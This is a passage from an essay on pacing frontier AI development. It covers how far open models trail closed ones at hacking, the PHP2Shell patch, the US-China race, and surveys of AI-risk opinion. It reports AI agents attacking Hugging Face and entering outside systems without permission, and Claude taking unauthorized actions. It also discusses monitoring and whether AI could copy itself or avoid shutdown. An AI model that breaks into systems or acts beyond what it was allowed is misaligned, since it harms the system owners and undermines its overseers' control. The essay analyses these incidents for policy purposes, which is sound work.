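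The best current estimate of the gap for hacking is therefore four to seven months. AISI found that the gap had narrowed since 2025, but Epoch AI's newer estimate is at the top of AISI's range, so the narrowing may have stopped. It is hard to tell whether it has, because the two groups use different tests.

AISI warned in July that these figures might not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps it had ever observed. In November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited an American developer's finding that the newest open model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, but restricting it kept this capability from the public for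 only about five months.

Other tests suggest that open models are further behind at the hardest part of the work, turning flaws into working attacks. Baptista and Chen give Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, which was then about two months old. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher at finding and confirming flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much lower at turning them into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the American and British institutes found in July that Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, never achieved the most severe kind of attack in 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in 20 on average. Defenders mainly need to find flaws and attackers need to exploit them, so these results suggest that open models have caught up first in the skill more useful for defense.

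All these gaps start from the day a closed model was released. Developers have their models before then, and could give defenders more time by giving them access earlier. Makers of open models can do this too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. Two weeks is short, though, compared with the months a difficult repair can take.

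The gap between closed and open models also depends on how fast the frontier moves. If the leading closed developers slowed down and the makers of open models did not, the gap would shrink, and defenders would have less time with each new capability before attackers got it. The effect would be smaller if open models owe much of their progress to distilling closed ones, because they would then have less to copy. People who want both a slowdown and strict access control therefore need to know how much open models' progress depends on distillation.

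### What defenders did with the time

The repair of PHP, the software behind about 70% of websites, is the best recent test of whether defenders can use a head start. Researchers had found several PHP bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In early August 2026, researchers at Calif, a security company, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to work out how an attacker could take over a machine through such bugs. According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), a small group then kept the discovery secret for about ten weeks while it prepared a fix that changed some 200 files. Details leaked on October 20, and the fix came out the next day.

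Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, judged nine days later that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. It was close, though. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first attempts to use the flaws came on October 17, four days before the fix, and that mass activity began soon after the fix. Many servers were also running outdated versions of PHP. By December, people in the industry were asking whether it had overreacted, a question Irei (2026) takes up in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. The absence of a disaster can't answer that, since either a good defense or a threat that was never very large could explain it.

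The case is better evidence for giving defenders a head start than for restricting models. Keeping the flaws secret gave the repairers ten weeks to fix them, but the secrecy would have been useless if attackers had found the same flaws with their own model. Restricting access makes that less likely for as long as attackers have no comparable model.

AI also helped to find two flaws in WordPress, the website software, but attackers were exploiting them on a large scale within hours of the fix, according to The Next Web's *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress flaws, and AI found the way in*. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, and AI makes it cheap to develop an attack from there. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 per release.

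An invented example shows how much a few months can matter. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw on its first day, developers need ten weeks to write the fix, and half of the remaining vulnerable systems install it every eight weeks. If attackers get an equally good model in less than ten weeks, every system is still vulnerable. If they get it after four months, the fix has been out for about seven weeks, and a little over half of systems are still vulnerable. After seven months, about a sixth are. Where owners take a year to update half of their equipment, more than three-quarters of it would still be vulnerable after either four or seven months.

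This example overstates the benefit of restriction, because it assumes that attackers need a model as good as the one that found the flaw. The Firefox result suggests that once a fix is public, a weaker open model is enough to exploit the flaw. Restriction can therefore protect users much better during the weeks when developers are writing a fix than during the weeks when everyone else is installing it. Writing fixes is slow enough that the earlier protection matters by itself. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired.

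Biological misuse, in which AI helps someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen, is harder to prepare for than hacking. Protecting people from a new pathogen can require a vaccine rather than a software update, and even Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took 11 months to be authorized. The measured gaps of four to seven months are for hacking, and AISI cautions against applying them to other abilities. But if the gap in biology were similar, it would close before a vaccine arrived. A filter on dangerous biology would have to hold for years to be of much use, and it would be pointless if another developer published the weights of a model with the same knowledge.

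### Who decides who gets access

Restricting access to a model gives power to whoever controls that access. Platformer quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that with Mythos Preview, a private company had powerful, previously unknown attacks on "almost every software project you've heard of". The June order raised the same concern about governments, since one decision in Washington cut off customers everywhere within days.

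Security researcher Joshua Saxe objects that restriction can also hurt defenders more than attackers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that attackers could now run near-frontier open models in secret, while most defenders could not get Mythos. This is a serious objection, since the Mythos access program has around 50 members and thousands of organizations have systems to protect. But Anthropic could address most of it without open release by vetting many more defenders.

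Open models have advantages that wider vetting wouldn't provide. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model, and be sure that nobody will take it away. They also pay less. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have used Chinese open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that hospitals can't change tactics in a week, as ransomware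 gangs can.

The main reply to all these objections is that nobody can undo an open release. A government can lift an order and a company can add customers, but neither can recall a model that people have downloaded. If it is unclear whether a model's capability is dangerous, keeping the model closed for now leaves the option of releasing it later. The House Homeland Security Committee chairmen write that users can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks this autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

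That argument is strongest for the first developer to reach a capability. If a competitor will publish something equivalent in five months, staying closed preserves the choice only until then. Concentrated power can also be irreversible. A company that leads in selling AI can lose its lead, but one that used sole control of a superintelligence to take over a country might keep power permanently. So people who fear permanent dictatorship can argue that restriction is the irreversible mistake, just as people who fear extinction or a pandemic can argue that openness is.

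The chairmen's remedies show how hard it is for one country to close the gap alone. They want Americans to keep track of where Chinese models are running and to build competitive American open models. These steps could reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers, but they would not stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3, and a strong American open model would give criminals another one to download.

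### Which dangers restriction can reach

Access control can replace a slowdown when the danger comes from outsiders and defenders can finish their work before the capability spreads. Defenders can now fix many software flaws in that time, provided the filters hold and nobody steals the weights. Slowing the frontier would then add little protection against hackers and would delay the models that defenders use. Defenders can't secure hospitals with old equipment or prepare for pandemics that quickly.

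A misaligned model is dangerous inside the developer, even before any customer has it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that in Anthropic's incidents, the company had deliberately turned off the models' normal cyber safeguards for testing. Vetting customers would not have prevented any of these incidents. In the August report that raised its misalignment rating, Anthropic also said it had no plan to release an internal model that appeared to be stronger than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

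Amodei makes a similar distinction between misuse, which depends on the safeguards around a model, and loss of control, which depends on how carefully developers train the model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back. Developers can also restrict their own employees' access. Johnson reports that Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and that it will try waiting two weeks before using new frontier models to help train later ones. But keeping a model from the company's researchers also slows development, because AI now does much of the work of building AI.

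Strict secrecy can make misalignment harder to catch. When only a developer's staff can use a model, only they can notice it misbehaving, and they have commercial reasons to continue despite the problem. Anthropic has given METR and two other outside organizations "employee-like access" to its models, which lets them look for such problems without a public release.

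## Evidence on the race between companies and between countries

Holding a model back for testing or repairs gives rivals time to catch up. People who want the United States to race think this disadvantage outweighs the gain in safety. Their argument depends on four factual premises: a rival is close behind, the rival would not slow down if the leader did, a lead turns into lasting power, and the current leader would use that power better than the rival would.

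### How close China is

Most recent estimates put the American lead over China at between four and nine months. The AI Futures Project says four to eight. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, said in October that it was about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The writer Dan Wang gives six to nine in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*.

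Release dates suggest a similar gap. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) pointed out that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in China on October 23, scored 162 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. GPT-5.5 Pro had been the first model to exceed that score, on April 23, six months earlier. Release dates leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

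The gap also depends on which skill is tested. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, says its earlier K3 model performs about as well as the best American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. But K3 never succeeded at the most severe kind of attack in the American and British hacking tests. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the overall gap "narrow and fragile" in Chan and Castillo (2026), *As the world debates the risks of AI*.

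### How long the lead would last in a slowdown

All these estimates describe the gap while both countries are advancing. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the important question for pacing is how the gap would change if the United States slowed down. Some Chinese progress comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The rest depends on American work, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research, so it would slow down too.

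The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the American frontier stopped advancing. Closing a gap of four to eight months in that time would mean advancing at one-third to two-thirds of the recent American pace.

Suppose American companies lead China by six months, and China can progress at half their recent pace without American help. If American companies stopped, they would lose the lead in 12 months. If they slowed to a quarter of their recent pace, they would lose it in 24 months, and if they slowed to half, they would keep it indefinitely. But if China could maintain the full pace without American help, American companies that slowed to half would lose the lead in 12 months. Amodei wants democracies to slow by no more than their lead, so the length of slowdown he could support depends heavily on how much China relies on American work.

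*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the more important American advantage is in computing power, where the United States leads China by about nine to one, or seven to one by Wang's figure. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American company could match its counterpart's speed with 29% of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

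That advantage would shrink if China pooled its chips, a possibility the AI Futures Project raised in an earlier forecast. Parrack's numbers imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. If three equal Chinese companies merged their projects, the American company would have 1.17 times as much compute as the merged project and would be about 8% faster. Theft could erase the lead in models much faster. Parrack calls that lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the weights or the methods behind them, and thinks pacing would give American companies time to improve their security.

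### Whether American companies would slow down together

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said they would prefer a joint pause. The next month, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research.

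These statements are weak evidence that companies would slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same, because a company that planned to break an agreement could also say it wanted one.

Some companies have since accepted limits. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's September essay, according to Karpf. The White House accord of the same month doesn't limit the speed of AI development, but six companies have agreed under it to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

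Anthropic went further in November, when Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

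Lifland reports that the pretraining delay has an effect of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The waiting periods have a larger effect if companies keep to them throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how much they would delay superintelligence.

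| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

During each wait, a company can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even 126 days is far less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain. The two sets of results agree closely, but they don't confirm each other because they come from the same model.

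Amodei also expects restraint to spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He admits that this works best for a leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example therefore encourages other companies to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety.

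A rival might publish a safety report or let in evaluators to help it recruit. Giving up months of progress is a much larger sacrifice, and Amodei's examples don't show that companies will copy it.

### Whether China would slow down

China's government may not be racing toward the same goal. In testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in manufacturing, health care and other fields, not to achieve AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also says that China isn't obviously trying to reach superintelligence first. It attributes much of the talk of a race to American technology companies, which have an interest in exaggerating the threat. It adds that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which would be odd if it were trying to win a race.

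Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow". If the leader slowed down, a country that follows closely would tend to slow down too, even without an agreement, once it had nothing left to copy. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than that. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

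The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about how fast to develop it. After a summit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting incidents. Trump met Xi Jinping again in November and said they would "do some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's official account of the meeting adds little detail.

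Four days before Trump made his remark, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article didn't call for slowing AI development, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

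American proposals to slow down have also met with suspicion. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a summary of a Chinese state newspaper by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports Chinese experts as saying that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI want to contain China. Amodei gives them some grounds for suspicion, since he wants to coordinate with China while keeping export controls that hold it back. Lifland proposes that the United States pause first, partly to show that it is serious. The think tank IFP suggests the smaller step of using the two countries' AI dialogue to draft guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. There is no public evidence so far that China would match an American slowdown, and the United States has not slowed down enough to test whether it would.

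### Whether a lead becomes lasting power

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage". The argument is that AI will take over AI research and speed up progress so much that a lead of a few months becomes a large difference in technology. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast of a century's technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a country with a six-month lead would be ahead by five years of ordinary progress.

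Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no single advance has to be decisive. A country at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The follower might also speed up or steal the leader's model. They cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggesting that countries are slow to turn such advances into military dominance. Armies still need large numbers of weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

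In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes a similar point about Amodei's warning that China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies, and argues that a better model doesn't supply the minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers that a fleet of drones requires. But Bauschard accepts that a specific gap could be dangerous, for example if China could attack American infrastructure with software that American systems couldn't detect or stop.

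The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI isn't a winner-take-all market. In April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. This is good evidence that a small lead doesn't win customers today, when Chinese models are much cheaper. It is weak evidence about whether a small lead would matter for AI that can do its own research, the kind Aschenbrenner had in mind.

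Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle to domination. Advanced AI might help a country find its enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defense that nothing could get through. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if superintelligence supported them, but nobody can test this in advance.

A rival that believed an AI lead would be decisive would also have a strong reason to prevent one. Bauschard warns that a large American lead could look to China like "a closing window" in which to act, perhaps against Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would attack another over what looks like harmless research, especially while politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger would grow if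 one country's AI were visibly improving itself. If a lead would be decisive, then, winning is more valuable, but a rival that believes this is less likely to let the leader win peacefully.

### Whether the winner would use it better

Aschenbrenner feared that an authoritarian state with superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues consider this fear reasonable but point out that an American monopoly could also help someone become a dictator in the United States. They doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead to establish an international safety regime, since it has pursued "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about alignment. There is still good reason to expect less abuse from a democracy, provided its elections, courts and free press continue to restrain a government that controls superintelligence.

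Amodei adds that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", in a passage that Bauschard quotes. Incidents in 2026 make it hard to accept that American companies are preventing these risks. Parrack lists systems that OpenAI's agents entered without permission, including a Medicare statistics portal in Australia, and reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity. Chinese companies may have had worse failures that nobody has disclosed, so these incidents don't show that Chinese companies are safer.

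The winner's values matter only if the winner controls the AI. As an invented example, suppose an American victory is worth 100, a Chinese victory 20 and loss of control 0. Suppose also that if the United States paces itself, it has a 70% chance of winning, and whoever wins has an 80% chance of keeping control. The expected value of pacing is 0.8 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20), or 60.8. If racing raises the American chance of winning to 90%, its expected value is 92 times the chance of keeping control. Racing is better only if that chance is above about 66%. In this example, even a strong preference for an American victory doesn't justify every risk taken to secure one.

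### The best case for staying ahead

A country can benefit from a lead even if the lead never becomes decisive. Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy lead would let the United States give up some of it to do extra alignment work at the most dangerous stage. A country with no lead can't slow down alone without falling behind. In its paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would also help them negotiate with China about safety.

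A moderate chance of a serious gap in cyberweapons is reason enough for the United States to keep a lead over China, so this argument doesn't require proof that losing the race would mean permanent subjection. But the United States could also keep its lead by slowing China down, for example by enforcing export controls, protecting its companies' secrets and making their models harder to distill.

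It is less clear that anyone can secure a lasting lead. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes the belief that someone can as hubris, and the lead over China has so far stayed well under Anthropic's target of 12 months. A longer lead might also make China more anxious to act while it still can. The models of competition suggest that it would make the weaker side less willing to pause, unless the stronger side offered to share the benefits. The case for a lead is therefore strongest when the leader plans to use it to improve safety and can convince its rival that it will.

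### Whether pacing protects the leading companies

Karpf says Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic", because the law would require competitors to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but not strong enough to outweigh his commercial ambitions. The Daily Wire, a right-wing outlet, similarly accuses Anthropic of using the threat from China to justify rules that only Anthropic could navigate.

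Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks inside a company would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators who earned a fifth as much would eventually apply for one. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have legal authority. Karpf compares the voluntary arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

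Whether slowing AI development favors the leading company depends on the rule. A fixed cap on capability would restrict the leader first, and smaller companies could keep improving until they reached the cap, so the leader would lose its advantage. A rule that slowed every company by the same proportion would instead preserve the present ranking, and expensive audits would favor companies that can afford them. A government could reduce the burden of audits on smaller companies by exempting those well below the frontier and paying the evaluators itself.

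Amodei's second essay also contains proposals that don't obviously help Anthropic. As quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules.

Anthropic's sacrifices are a less convincing answer, because the training delay was short and the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Investors may have thought the delay would cost little or the proposed law would help the company. A commercial motive is a good reason to let someone other than Anthropic write the rules, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is.

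### What a natural test would look like

When one company slows down for its own reasons, researchers can watch whether the others follow, and they have already had several chances to do so. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described a lull among the leading companies, with no formal agreement to slow down. OpenAI later had to pause training and scrapped the release of a model in September, and Parrack estimates that such setbacks delayed it by weeks to months. Anthropic's delay is under way now.

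To use such an event as a test, forecasters would record when they expected each rival to start its next large training run, release its next model and buy more chips, then compare these forecasts with what happened. If rivals moved earlier than expected, they were exploiting the delay, while if they moved later, they may have been matching it. If they moved when expected, slowing down alone wouldn't provoke a faster race, but rivals would still build the systems the slower company had put off.

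The events of 2026 are poor tests because many companies were reacting to the same shock. After the attack on Hugging Face, a rival might have slowed down to check its own agents, whatever OpenAI did. Release dates also lag behind companies' decisions. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro less than four weeks after OpenAI scrapped its model, but it had probably done most of the training before then. Training start dates and the share of compute used for training would show a reaction sooner. Companies usually keep both secret, but evaluators working inside the companies could report them.

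The slowdown would also have to be large enough to notice. Suppose companies release a major model every four months on average, with a standard deviation of one month, and researchers observe the next release from each of three rivals. The researchers could distinguish a shift from chance only if it averaged more than about five weeks. A six-week delay at one company, which postpones dangerous capabilities by a few days, is unlikely to shift rivals' releases by that much.

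A test of China's response could instead measure whether Chinese progress slows when American companies withhold their newest models for several months. A slowdown would suggest that China depends heavily on American work and that the United States could slow down for longer than its present lead. If Chinese companies kept up their pace, the racers' first two premises would look much stronger.

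## Surveys and structured disagreement among experts

Researchers can also study the dispute over speed by asking people what they prefer and what would change their minds. In many polls, most Americans say AI is moving too fast, but it is much harder to learn why they think so. The most careful attempts to trace a disagreement about AI to its source have involved small groups of experts and focused on how dangerous AI is rather than how fast it should advance.

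### What people prefer

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 2% thought it was advancing too slowly, 19% thought the pace was about right, and 16% weren't sure.

In late September, after the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's first essay on pacing, 64% of adults in an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly". Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a speed, so a comparison with Pew's February poll has to leave out people who were unsure. On that basis, "too quickly" had 75% in the Pew poll and 65% in the AP-NORC poll. But the two polls worded the question differently,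 so they can't show a trend in either direction or rule out that the summer's events changed people's minds.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports another September poll, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a June Reuters/Ipsos poll that measured worry instead of preferred speed. In that poll, 73% of Americans were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68% in 2023, and 53% feared AI could put someone in their household out of work.

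The views of people who work on AI are harder to determine. The 2,778 AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. They answered before AI did much AI research, so their views may have changed. The number of frontier-company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* does not measure what share of their colleagues agree with it.

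### Why a majority for slowing doesn't reveal the reason

The AP-NORC poll also asked what the US government should prioritize. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 80% of adults called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

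These answers overlap too much to show why people think AI is moving too fast. If 64% of adults think so and 80% care a lot about human control, between 44% and 64% hold both opinions. The range is the same for protecting workers. The poll is therefore equally consistent with a public that mainly fears losing control of AI and one that mainly fears for its jobs. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota who put job losses first and imagined driverless trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night. A year's delay to make AI safer would do little for him if the trucks still arrived afterward.

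A pollster could ask people who want AI slowed whether they would still want this if they were certain that AI would stay under human control. A second question could ask whether they would still want it if they were certain that AI would not threaten jobs. If many people changed their answer when assured about control and few did when assured about jobs, control would be the weightier consideration, in the sense that removing that concern would change more people's minds.

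Some polls come closer by making people choose between two considerations. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted breakthroughs sooner, even if that meant some mistakes. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, eight in ten preferred a careful approach that manages potential risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

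Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most voters wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress, but that most still picked safety when they had to choose. This is fairly good evidence that competition with China isn't the American public's overriding concern. The polls are weaker evidence about which concerns outweigh it, because "potential risks" covers everything from lost jobs to extinction.

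The size of the majority also depends on what people have just read. America's New Majority Project asked voters about AI policy, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33%, but 50% still preferred limits. No comparison group answered twice without the message about China, so some of the rise may come from people giving the answer they thought the pollster wanted.

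### Experiments on changing people's minds

A cleaner test would randomly assign people to read different arguments and then ask everyone how fast they want AI to be developed. Few experiments have done exactly this. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an early survey experiment on messages about an arms race between the two countries, and concludes that communicating the dangers of a race "requires explaining policy trade-offs". Later studies have mostly measured how arguments change beliefs about risk.

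AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports on what its organizers call a casual survey of about 500 members of the American public. The arguments that most increased people's estimates of doom were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people using catastrophic tools or events moving too quickly. Arguments about dangerous new agents, which are closer to misalignment, ranked lower. An appeal to expert opinion, which campaigners often use, ranked last.

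AI Impacts also found that adding counterarguments reversed the direction of the arguments' effect. Measuring an argument's weight by how far it moves people therefore gives different results depending on whether the other side gets to reply. AI Impacts suggested adding a response to each counterargument next time, but acknowledged that this might reverse the effect again.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a March 2026 event about Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterwards. Before and after the event, people gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power,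 assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. They chose from seven ranges, and their median estimate rose by only one range, from 50% to 70%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer.

| How much people had heard about the topic | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
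|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The less people had heard before, the more the event changed their views. The experts' decline comes from only two people, so it could easily be chance, but the pattern in the other groups is clear. It suggests that an argument's persuasiveness depends as much on the audience as on the argument itself.

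The study had no control group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him. The audience was also unusually worried to begin with. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. Kestin and Soares also didn't ask about the speed of AI development. They asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and agreement rose from 93% to 96%, but someone can agree with that and still oppose a slowdown.

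### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 examining whether informed people could settle their differences over AI risk, a stronger test than one evening's discussion. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The researchers recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were skeptical of the danger. Everyone in the concerned group was an expert on the subject. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and two were experts.

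The participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world's population stayed below one million or its annual economic output stayed below $1 trillion. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among skeptics, leaving the concerned group's median about 170 times the skeptics'.

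Little of the small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Lack of time, misunderstanding, and disagreement over whether powerful AI is coming don't explain the stalemate well. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments accurately. Both groups saw a roughly 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

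The concerned participants and the skeptics disagreed much more about what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450. The two groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a wider set of disasters within the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or in human well-being. Many skeptics therefore saw the danger as real but distant, and a one-year slowdown now would presumably do little about a disaster four centuries away.

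The two groups reached these forecasts from different starting points. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

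### What would change each side's mind

Participants then searched for cruxes, mostly questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift their estimates for 2100. The best one for both groups was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics would become more worried if that happened, and concerned participants would become less worried if years of further progress passed without such a finding.

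Otherwise the two lists had little in common. The concerned group's strongest cruxes were about alignment and alignment research. The skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The attacks of 2026 at least partly provide such demonstrations. The near-term economic effects of AI, though often debated, weren't a strong crux for either group. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that in many cases, answering one group's questions wouldn't persuade the other.

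They ranked the cruxes by two measures. One is a question's value of information, which is how much someone expects the answer to change their estimate, given how likely each answer is. A question about an event that would completely change someone's mind has little value if the event almost certainly won't happen.

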